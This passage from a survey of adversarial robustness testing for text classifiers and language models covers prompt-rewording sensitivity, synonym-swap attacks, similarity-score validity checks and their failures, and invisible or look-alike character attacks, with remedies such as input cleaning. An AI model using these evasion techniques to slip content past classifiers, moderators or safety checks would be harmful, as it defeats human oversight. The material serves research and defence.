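Suppose a model is 95 per cent accurate with each of 12 wordings, so its average accuracy and its accuracy with the worst wording are both 95 per cent. Its worst-case accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly under all 12 wordings. If the errors fall on the same questions every time, this is also 95 per cent. If they fall independently, it is only 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, and with 100 wordings it would be less than 1 per cent. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the tester states how many wordings they tried. Random variation between runs also lowers it, even if the wording has no effect.

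*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, who looked for the worst version of each individual request. In that study, Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) scored 9.38 per cent with its worst prompts, 45.48 points below its score with the best. This gap does not contradict Hua and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.005, nor the reverse, because the two figures measure different quantities on different models and tasks.

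### Reworded medical questions

Alkaeed (2026) warns in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that small changes in wording can make medical models unsafe. The study tested GPT-3.5 (2022), Llama 3 (2024), its medical derivative BioLlama3, and two older medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT (both 2019), on 100 prompts from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Lexical changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "fever" with "pyrexia". Syntactic changes altered the structure of the text and sometimes its terms. The table gives the percentage of responses counted as valid.

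| Model | Original | Lexical change | Syntactic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.23 | 96.12 | 94.20 |
| Llama 3 | 99.43 | 96.23 | 94.81 |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.04 | 96.28 | 93.23 |
| BioLlama3 | 99.12 | 96.10 | 93.30 |
| BioBERT | 98.11 | 95.67 | 93.43 |

The largest fall in Alkaeed's table is 5.8 points, and scores above 90 count as "Very Stable" on the paper's own scale, yet the abstract says that models "often break down under syntactic reordering". BioLlama3, which the paper names as the most robust model, was the steadiest only at following instructions about format. Under syntactic changes, its share of valid responses and both of its scores for similarity to the correct answer fell more than any other model's.

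A fall of five points could still matter in medicine. In one example, the model changed its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary oedema after a syntactic change. However, some changes may have altered the question. One listed substitution replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". The high starting scores are also puzzling, because Alkaeed used ClinicalBERT and BioBERT without further training, and such models do not normally write answers. The validity rate may have measured something easier than choosing the right diagnosis.

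### Results for recent models

A rewording test on a current model needs a baseline, because many models' answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer survey questions in the role of particular respondents, running each prompt ten times. On one question, agreement between runs (1 is perfect) was 0.97 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Gemini 3 Flash (2025), but only 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini (2026). If a tester reworded the prompt for GPT-5.4-mini and ran each version once, much of the change in its answers would come from this variation between runs rather than from the rewording.

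*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 30 runs of the same prompt as a baseline for comparison with the answers to five reformulations, using 15 questions about bird flu. On 13 of the questions, GPT-5 (2025) gave more similar answers across reformulations than across repeated runs. Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant difference. The study therefore found no sign that these reformulations added to the ordinary variation between runs.

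Strong models show very little sensitivity on multiple-choice questions that they almost always answer correctly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no extra instructions, with an expert persona, and with a required format. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 per cent respectively, Claude Opus 4 (2025) 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) 98.6, 97.8 and 98.2. The models made so few errors with each prompt that these similar scores can hide only a few answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

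The strongest models also gave fairly consistent moral and medical judgements across prompts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5 (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) and Qwen3.5-397B (2026) each kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten dilemmas when they were paraphrased. With ten pairs, these rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well each model's answers about medical images agreed across prompts. In one of its two tests, GPT-5 scored 0.75, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) 0.76 and the open model Qwen2-VL (2024) 0.80, compared with 0.39 for LLaVA 1.5 (2023) and 0.05 for Janus-Pro (2025).

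Small models can still reverse their behaviour when a prompt is reworded. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B (2025) had to decide whether to approve a request or pass it on to a more capable system. Under one wording it approved 1.2 per cent of the requests it should have passed on, and under two others it approved all of them. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of request, stayed near 50 per cent throughout, so the model could not really tell them apart, and the wording determined which answer it gave to almost all of them.

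Average accuracy can also hide changes in the answers of models that have some ability at the task. In *perturber* (2026), swapping easily confused words barely changed each tested model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge but changed about 50 of its answers. *The Wording Effect* (2026) checks that each rewording keeps the correct answer, then counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In one example, after a change in sentence structure, Phi-4 (2024) replied that it did not have enough information to solve a problem whose answer was 188 mm.

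The newest models in these studies vary noticeably on an open-ended task. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine a creature from another planet and scores how novel its structure is. The table shows average scores for four models from 2026 under the original prompt and five rewordings, which made changes such as replacing "imagine" with "picture" or "creature" with "organism".

| Wording | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
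|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 3.07 | 2.16 | 3.20 |
| A | 6.57 | 4.10 | 3.43 | 5.40 |
| B | 3.80 | 2.53 | 2.00 | 3.80 |
| C | 4.50 | 5.07 | 2.27 | 5.07 |
| D | 3.97 | 2.13 | 2.97 | 4.10 |
| E | 3.93 | 4.27 | 1.80 | 4.13 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads under the original prompt but comes third under wordings C and E. GPT-6 Astra comes last under D and first under E. Each model gave only ten responses per rewording, so chance accounts for some of these differences. The rewordings may also differ slightly in meaning, since "living being" covers plants and microbes, which "creature" usually does not. A model that invents stranger things when given the broader term may be following the prompt correctly.

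## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning and label

A model that changes its answer after an edit has made an error only if the correct answer stayed the same. Suppose an attack changes a classifier's label on 80 of 100 texts that it had classified correctly, but people would still give the original label to only 50 of those 80 altered texts. The attack success rate is 80 per cent, but the attack has exposed errors on only 50 texts. On the other 30, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. It may still be vulnerable on those 30 texts, because a search limited to edits that preserve the correct label might have found one that causes an error.

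An altered text is valid if people would still give it the original's correct label. Attacks usually check whether it still has the same meaning, which is a different condition. When the task was to date English text, replacing "why" with "wherefore" kept the meaning but changed the label. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example of the reverse. A reviewer wrote that a film "may please those who love" noisy pop songs, but predicted that science fiction fans would leave in disgust. An attack changed the first part to "may displease those who hate" them. This changed the sentence's meaning, but the review is still negative.

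The label matters most in a robustness test. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a change to a question as harmless if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. Many studies simply assume that their changes meet these conditions. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which alters only spelling and punctuation, keeps the original labels and acknowledges that it did not verify them text by text. This assumption is reasonable for a missing comma but much weaker for a replaced adjective.

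### Turning a similarity score into a constraint

An attack may try thousands of edits, too many for people to check, so its designers use an automatic similarity score S and accept x′ if S(x, x′) is at least a threshold ε. Most of these scores compare vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Some attacks set a maximum distance between word vectors instead of a minimum cosine, but Morris and colleagues point out that the two rules are equivalent for vectors of length 1, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). A minimum cosine of 0.9, for example, is the same as a maximum distance of about 0.45. How the vectors were made and where the threshold is set matter more than which rule is used.

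Ordinary word vectors place "good" near "bad", so TextFooler and the genetic attack use counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested how well a similarity threshold on these vectors separates proper synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The threshold separated out antonyms almost perfectly (0.980), but did much worse with synonyms of the wrong sense (0.627). In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a proper replacement, while "urge" belongs to another sense of "recommend". Other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", scored 0.433 because they tended to lie closer to the original than its proper synonyms did. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of tense and number, which are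 often ungrammatical.

Synonyms taken from a dictionary can still have the wrong sense. PWWS, an attack from 2019, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense, but it ignores the grouping. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories. They found that 20.2 per cent of the replacements matched the sense of the original word and 75.4 per cent belonged to another sense. A program identified the sense of each original word, so some of the mismatches may be its errors. The figures also measure changes in meaning, not in labels, and a sports report with several badly chosen synonyms is usually still recognisable as one, though it may be hard to follow.

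*Sentence encodings.* A sentence encoder E turns a whole text into one vector, and the score is cos(E(x), E(x′)). Many attacks use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). According to Morris, TextFooler and BAE required a minimum cosine of only 0.5, and another attack required 0.8. Chiang and Lee took news stories that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had chosen. Antonyms lowered the USE score about as much as synonyms did, and even with random common words the average score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Changing one word has less effect on the encoding of a long text, so TextFooler encodes only the 15 words around each replacement.

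The weakness is clearest with negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. With a recent encoder, changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticises the standard definition of similarity in this research for relying mainly on topic and ignoring negation. By that definition, a sentence and its negation are similar.

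Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same failure in a working system that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. A better threshold would hardly have helped, because the harmful rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful ones between 0.869 and 0.993. Rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" were a worse case than negation, and nearly always scored higher than the faithful rewrites.

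Frias attributes this to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of its words, so a score that follows wording will rank the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two of nine encoder configurations ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Word-swap attacks also leave most of the text unchanged, so a stronger encoder than USE might work reasonably well on them. However, the evidence is thin, since Frias used only ten pairs of each kind, labelled by one person.

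*Token matching.* BLEU and chrF give a high score to any text with one word changed, whatever the word. BERTScore compares the tokens by their vectors in context. It matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

where n is the number of tokens in x. It does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. Suppose an attack puts an antonym into a 20-word text, the antonym's best match has a similarity of 0.8, and every other word matches perfectly. The average is then 0.99. In practice the antonym also shifts the vectors of its neighbours, but an average over tokens still gives one decisive word little weight.

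### Setting the thresholds by asking people

Morris and colleagues asked people whether attacks with such constraints preserve meaning. They took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset. For each example, ten online workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the texts were. Morris and colleagues avoided that question because people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words.

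They proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below that minimum. The gap between the attacks is hard to interpret because TextFooler had attacked BERT on three datasets, while the genetic attack had attacked an older network on one. The workers also disagreed with each other. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer.

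*PromptRobust* reports a much better result for attacks on prompts. Five volunteers compared 100 altered prompts with the originals and found at least 85 per cent acceptable. However, *PromptRobust* had tuned its attacks to keep the meaning, and an altered prompt can probably pass a yes-or-no question about equivalence more easily than it can reach an average rating of 4 out of 5.

Morris and colleagues then used human answers to choose stricter thresholds. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity for words at 0.90, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. For sentences, they generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the first survey. At 0.98, people on average agreed that the altered sentences kept their meaning. This threshold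 is specific to the encoder they used, a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, and the same value would mean something different with USE.

They added a grammar checker and called the attack TFAdjusted. Its average ratings were 4.06 on IMDB (long film reviews), 4.18 on MR (single sentences from film reviews) and 3.94 on Yelp (business reviews). The Yelp rating was slightly below their own minimum. The table gives the attack success rate (%) against BERT for TextFooler, TFAdjusted, and TFAdjusted with one constraint removed. SNLI and MNLI are tasks of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

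| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

When the paper compares TextFooler's search with the genetic one, it gives a figure for TextFooler on MR of 91.1 per cent instead of 86.6, without explaining the difference. Under the strict constraints, people rated the output of the two searches almost equally, at 4.06 and 4.11.

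The word threshold accounts for most of the fall in success. On IMDB, removing it made the attack as successful as TextFooler, so the sentence threshold of 0.98 did almost nothing by itself, probably because the reviews are long. People set the word threshold by looking at isolated pairs of words, so it doesn't reflect the sense a word has in a particular sentence, and it presumably also rejects replacements that would be good in context. Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Their figures support this for the synonyms that TFAdjusted permits, but don't show how many valid examples the constraints excluded, so the true rate on MR could be well above 10.6 per cent.

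In one of their ten randomly chosen attempts on MR, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack, although "just memorable" is arguably more favorable than "hardly memorable". In another, a sentence about missteps that send a riveting story "down the path of the mundane" is labeled positive. The attack changed BERT's prediction to negative, which most readers would consider correct. TextFooler succeeded in nine of the ten attempts and TFAdjusted in one, where it replaced "clever bits" with "clever traits".

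Morris and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the changes, by mixing original MR sentences with altered ones and asking which a computer had altered. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. People were right 69.2 per cent of the time with TextFooler's examples and 58.8 per cent with TFAdjusted's, so the stricter constraints on meaning and grammar also made the changes harder to notice. In the TextFooler test, people identified 57 per cent of the altered sentences but also mistook 19 per cent of the genuine sentences for altered ones.

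Finally, they added the examples from each attack to BERT's training data. TextFooler's 7,382 examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and TFAdjusted's 825 slightly raised it. Invalid examples add wrong labels to the training data, so one would expect a small loss of accuracy. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

### Attacking the similarity score

A similarity score usually comes from a neural network, and an attack can mislead that network too. Morris calls the resulting texts second-order adversarial examples. In one, a model had to decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". The attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". But USE gave the original and altered sentences a cosine similarity of 0.93, so a typical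 attack would have treated their meanings as the same and counted the model's correct answer as an error.

To measure how easily this happens, Morris built an attack that replaced at least three words with antonyms, used the language model GPT-2 to exclude unlikely words, and succeeded if the similarity score stayed above a threshold ε. A second attack replaced words with synonyms to mislead a classifier while also keeping the similarity above ε. Morris plotted the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack as ε varied. If the score is good, many synonym attacks succeed at values of ε where few antonym attacks do, so the area under the curve is large. Dividing this area by the product of the two maximum success rates gives the ACCS (Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic), which ranges from 0 to 1. For example, if the maximum rates are 0.7 and 0.3 and the area is 0.105,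 the ACCS is 0.5.

Over nine combinations of dataset and classifier, USE scored between 0.383 and 0.730 and BERTScore between 0.290 and 0.590. USE did better every time, though once by only 0.001. BERTScore had done better than USE on two fixed collections of sentence pairs that share most of their words, one of which Morris had built to resemble the output of an attack. So a score that does well on a fixed collection may still do poorly when a program searches for its mistakes. Morris suggests that BERTScore works better for changes of one or two words and USE for larger ones.

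At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack, and Morris infers that most adversarial examples may reflect real errors by the classifier. This seems too optimistic. Chiang and Lee later found that most of the replacements PWWS took from WordNet, the source of Morris's synonyms, had the wrong sense, and changing three words to antonyms is harder to hide than changing one. Morris also cites the earlier survey as showing that people found the meaning preserved about 65 per cent of the time. The survey reported average ratings rather than shares, and its rating of 3.28 out of 5 is 65.6 per cent, so this figure may be a rating mistaken for a share.

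### Language models as validity checkers

Researchers can use a large language model to compare the two texts and check whether the right answer has changed, which is a more direct test than cosine similarity. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check exam-style questions altered by typos, deleted function words, merged words or split words. GPT-5 flagged only five of 2,400 altered questions as having lost crucial information. In those five, the alterations affected words that the logic depended on, such as "greater than", or the "of" or "to" in a statement about quantities.

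Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94 per cent of the time. The 6 per cent of disagreement is about thirty times the failure rate based on GPT-5's labels. If the experts' sample was typical, GPT-5 rejected almost none of it, so nearly all the disagreements were over questions that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. The experts would then have rejected about 6 per cent of the questions, and the preservation rate would be nearer 94 per cent than the 99.8 per cent that Romanou and colleagues report. They also cite an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and altered questions as support, but Frias's reversed drug instruction scored almost the same, though with a different encoder.

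*LBA* had GPT-4o check examples from five synonym attacks on BERT. On film reviews, GPT-4o's consistency rate was between 60.6 and 66.2 per cent, with LBA's own examples scoring slightly higher than the rest. A low rate may mean that an attack succeeded by altering the meaning, as *LBA* assumes, or that the edits that misled BERT also misled GPT-4o, and the rate cannot distinguish between the two. On news topics, three of the other attacks scored between 75.5 and 82.1 per cent, perhaps because clumsy synonyms obscure a topic less than an opinion.

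Smaller models trained to judge whether one text follows from another have been less dependable. Frias tried one as a replacement for the cosine check. It separated harmful from faithful rewrites fairly well on one set of texts, scoring 0.831 where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.533 on a set written separately.

A tester can examine the checker before relying on it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses two kinds of rewrite to test a model that grades responses. The model should change its verdict when a rewrite reverses the correct verdict but keeps the topic and structure, and keep its verdict when a rewrite changes only the wording. For a validity check, the test texts should include the output of real attacks, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that harmful-content judges that did well on ordinary data could fail on text produced under attack.

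Asking people to label the altered text is the most direct way to check whether its label has changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) did this for word-based attacks in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*

### Semantic robustness

All of these checks try to ensure that the label stays the same. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) argues that this restricts robustness tests to a narrow and rather trivial part of language. A model may classify "the movie was good" correctly under every synonym swap and still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", which the test doesn't cover because no series of single-word swaps turns one phrase into the other.

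They propose testing a model against a linguistic rule R, such as "negate the sentence". The rule turns a text into a set of new texts, and an idealised judge, which they call an oracle, rejects any that no longer fit the task and supplies the correct label for the rest. If p is the model's performance on ordinary texts and p′ its performance on the new ones, the model is semantically robust to the rule when

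E[p′] ≥ p − τ

for a small tolerance τ. The formula does not require the label to stay the same. From "the movie was good", the rule may produce "the movie was not good", and a robust model has to change its answer. Word swaps fit the definition as one possible rule.

Such a test therefore needs a correct label for every new text, whereas a word-swap test reuses the old one. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska obtained the labels by writing templates. One produces sentences such as "It is false that this thriller movie is very good", which are negative whichever genre or positive adjective a program inserts. They wrote other templates for mixed sentiment and sarcasm. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The first four models are small networks of about 40,000 parameters, and the accuracy for each is an average over 20 copies.

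| Model | Ordinary reviews | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 90 | 40 | 47 | 51 |
| Convolutional | 91 | 40 | 50 | 47 |
| LSTM | 91 | 48 | 51 | 56 |
| Self-attention | 90 | 48 | 55 | 52 |
| BERT | 90 | 79 | 70 | 85 |

All five models were about equally accurate on ordinary reviews, but BERT was far more accurate on the other three tests. None of the small networks did better than guessing on negation, and two did worse, as one would expect of a model that reacts to "bad" and ignores "not". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska attribute BERT's lead to its long training on unlabelled text.

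They also tested small networks trained by interval bound propagation, the method that had produced high certified accuracy against synonym swaps. They describe the results as comparable to or worse than those of ordinary training. The fully connected network fell from 47 to 29 per cent on mixed sentiment, but the convolutional network rose from 38 to 50 per cent on negation, and their table marks this rise as significant. Resistance to small changes in the vectors did not consistently improve or harm the networks' understanding of negation.

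Adding labelled examples of negation to the training data raised the LSTM's accuracy from 48 to 64 per cent and the self-attention network's from 48 to 60, while the two simpler networks hardly improved. In a separate experiment with 30 networks, similar training raised accuracy on negation from 49 to 55 per cent but lowered it on ordinary reviews from 90 to 88.

The definition compares averages, so here too gains and losses can cancel out. The labels also depend on the templates. One template labels sentences such as "This thriller movie is not very bad" as positive, but many readers would take that as faint praise at best. A model that labels the sentence negative may be close to those readers' interpretation.

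## How visible a change is

An altered text can keep its meaning and its correct label and still look odd. Whether a reader notices the change depends partly on whether they can see the original. A reader who sees "the food was good" next to "the food was bad" will notice the difference, but a reader who sees only the second has no reason to suspect that it was altered.

An attacker has more difficulty fooling readers who can compare the altered text with the original than readers who see only the altered text. If nobody can tell the two texts apart side by side, the altered one cannot look stranger than the original. But the people an attacker hopes to deceive, such as website moderators, rarely see the original, so a change that is noticeable side by side may still deceive them.

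Papers often call a change "imperceptible" without choosing between these tests, and Morris notes that the field has no agreed meaning for the word. Researchers who alter sound recordings can limit the change in decibels, which corresponds fairly well to what people hear, but those who alter text often count the changes instead.

### Counting the changes

The word-change rate, or modification rate, is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the text. Replacing "Great" with "Gargantuan" in "Great character interaction" gives a rate of one in three.

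The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Great" becomes "Gargantuan" in six edits, by replacing "e" with "g" and inserting five letters.

Character overlap compares short runs of characters, such as pairs of neighbours. If A and B are the sets of pairs in two strings, the Jaccard coefficient, which Zhang and colleagues list as a measure for whole words, is

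J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Good" contains the pairs go, oo and od, and "food" contains fo, oo and od. The words share two of the four distinct pairs, so J is 0.50. The last two columns of the table give a reader's likely view of each change.

| Change | Edits | Overlap | Meaning kept? | Odd without the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great → Gargantuan | 6 | 0 | Doubtful | Yes |
| good → bad | 3 | 0 | No | No |
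| beautiful → beuatiful | 2 | 0.45 | Yes | Usually |
| good → food | 1 | 0.50 | No | Depends on the sentence |
| great → great with a Cyrillic "а" | 1 | 0.33 | Yes | No |

Neither count ranks these changes usefully. Both place "food" closer to "good" than "beuatiful" is to "beautiful", although only the misspelling keeps the meaning. The Cyrillic letter substitution has a lower overlap than either, even though readers can't see it.

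In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the word-change rate as one sign of imperceptibility and treat an attack as failed if it changes more than 25 per cent of the words. Of the short examples above, this limit would reject "Gargantuan" and accept "the food was bad", which changes exactly one word in four.

The rate also makes changes to long texts seem less visible. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, TextFooler attacked BERT by changing 5.8 per cent of the words in long film reviews and 14.7 per cent in single review sentences. The long reviews had at most 100 words, so 5.8 per cent is up to six words on average, while 14.7 per cent of a typical 20-word sentence is about three. Someone reading the long review may therefore see twice as many strange words, even though the rate is less than half as high.

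An edit count can measure how much an attacker is allowed to change, or how many differences a reader with the original could find. It is exact, quick to compute and easy to reproduce. It doesn't measure how likely a reader without the original is to notice something, because that depends on which words changed and how well the new ones fit. It also doesn't measure how much the meaning changed, since changing one word is often enough to reverse it.

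### How alike two texts look

Replacing "o" with "0" counts as one edit, as does replacing it with "x", but a reader will recognise the word more easily with "0". Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, measured this visual resemblance between characters. They drew each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image, listed the brightness values of its 576 pixels, and compared the lists by cosine similarity.

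The program VIPER replaces each character, with probability p, by one that resembles it. It can choose replacements by comparing pictures of characters, by finding characters whose official descriptions name the same letter, or by using a fixed list that adds one accent to each letter.

Six people with native or near-native English tried to write out the original sentences. They exactly reproduced 75 per cent of the sentences that had only accents added and 72.5 per cent of the unaltered ones, where they made copying mistakes. At a replacement probability of 80 per cent, they got at least 93 per cent of the characters right on average, whichever source the replacements came from. They found replacements chosen by picture hardest, partly because these could turn "h" into "b" and also altered numbers.

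A 7 per cent error rate means about four wrong characters in a 60-character sentence, which could matter a good deal if they fall in a price or a date. The experiment also tested whether people could read the altered text, not whether they noticed the changes. Readers would notice accents on most of a sentence's letters even if they could read it easily.

The difficulty people had reading altered text was a poor guide to how much the alteration harmed the language models of 2019. When VIPER disturbed 40 per cent of the characters, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60 per cent of their normal score. Their losses were almost the same for plain accents as for the replacements chosen by description, which people found much harder to read.

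The harm can depend on a single step in preparing the text. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used VIPER to attack classifiers of abusive comments. The attack succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time against RoBERTa and at most 13 per cent of the time against BERT, because the version of BERT used removes accents before it reads the text. Removing accents for RoBERTa as well cut the rate to between 5 and 17 per cent. The altered comments looked the same to a reader in every case.

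A word is legible if a literate person can work out what it is, even if it is plainly altered. Many attacks change only one or two characters to try to keep words legible. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) measured legibility by asking people. They replaced letters in 7,600 common English words with similar-looking characters from more than 100 scripts, and collected 30,320 judgements from 150 online workers. Each worker saw two altered versions of a word, without the original, and either chose the more legible one or answered that both or neither were legible. For the test words, three workers judged each pair. All three agreed on 49.1 per cent of the pairs, and at least two agreed on 92.7 per cent.

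Seth and colleagues trained models on these judgements. The best model, adapted from a program that reads text in pictures, identified the more legible of two versions 86 per cent of the time and scored an F1 of 0.91 at deciding whether a single version was legible.

The F1 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every item legible would score about 0.82 on the same test. This estimate assumes that about 70 per cent of the test items were legible, as the model's accuracy, precision and recall (0.868, 0.914 and 0.895) imply. The paper gives 0.677 for that baseline, apparently from a more evenly divided set. On words with more than 40 per cent of their letters replaced, the model scored only 0.73.

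Seth and colleagues also tested how well the size of a change predicts legibility, measuring size by the share of letters replaced and how far down the list of look-alikes each replacement came. Predictions based on these two measures matched the researchers' own judgements of legible or illegible only 56.7 per cent of the time. When the task was to identify the more legible of two versions, the predictions were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The size of a change therefore helps predict legibility, but less than the shapes of the letters do.

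Seth and colleagues' scores probably understate legibility in real text, because their workers judged single words and a sentence usually helps a reader guess a damaged word. The scores may also overstate legibility, because the workers did not write down which word they had read, so someone who misread an altered word could still call it legible. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words because a worker would find nothing wrong with "ban" in place of "man", but "food" in place of "good" would pass in the same way. Eger and colleagues' task would have caught these mistakes because it had people write down what they read.

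### Characters that do not show

Computers store text as a series of numbered characters, and software draws, or renders, those characters on the screen. Some characters control the layout or the joining of letters and have no visible shape. If someone adds one to a text, the reader may see the same words while a model receives a different input.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, call a change imperceptible in either of two cases: standard software renders the altered text exactly as it renders the original, or the difference is too slight for an average reader to notice in common fonts. No reader is necessary to check the first condition, because a program can compare the two pictures. For the second, they suggest that a limit on the difference between pixels could replace human judgement. If r(x) is the picture of the text x, the limit is

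‖r(x′) − r(x)‖∞ ≤ ε

Research on images often limits the largest difference between corresponding pixels. The same limit can be applied to pictures of text, but it works less well there. With black letters on a white page, moving a stroke slightly turns some pixels from white to black, so the largest difference jumps almost at once from zero to the maximum. It can therefore distinguish identical pictures from different ones, but it hardly measures how different they look.

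When the original and altered text look identical on screen, the visual distance is zero, but the edit distance can be as large as the attacker likes. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters, so its edit distance from the plain title is 1,000. Readers see the same text as before, so for them the meaning, grammar and naturalness are unchanged. If a model then gives a wrong answer, the error can't be attributed to a badly chosen synonym.

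Whether a character stays hidden depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), which uses hidden characters to find out whether a model was trained on a document, examined 235 candidates in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Only 130 left no visible trace in any of them, and the paper warns that some of those may show up elsewhere. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that altered messages arrived intact and looked identical on Android and iOS. A claim that a change is invisible should therefore name the programs or devices used to check it.

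Boucher and colleagues found weaknesses of this sort in every system they tested, including commercial ones. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that the more an edit changed the sequence of tokens a model received, the more correct answers the model lost, and that invisible edits were as harmful as visible ones. A count of changed tokens may therefore predict a model's errors better than a count of changed characters or any measure of appearance.

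The usual remedy is to clean the text before it reaches the model. A program can delete invisible characters, replace look-alikes with ordinary letters, or convert the text to an image and read it back. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of characters, publishes tables of look-alikes that such a program can use. Deletion needs care because some invisible characters legitimately control how letters join. Amazon Web Services also warns that one round of deletion may not be enough, since removing some characters can bring together the pieces of another invisible character.

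*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise many look-alike characters and restore the originals, though they miss others that people read easily. The paper checked this by asking the models about a character, which is not quite the same as testing whether they can handle it inside a problem.

If a product cleans its input before the model reads it, a tester has to decide whether to test the model or the whole product. A model that fails on raw text may be safe inside such a product. Running the test with and without cleaning would show how much of the robustness comes from the model.

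### Misspellings that people write

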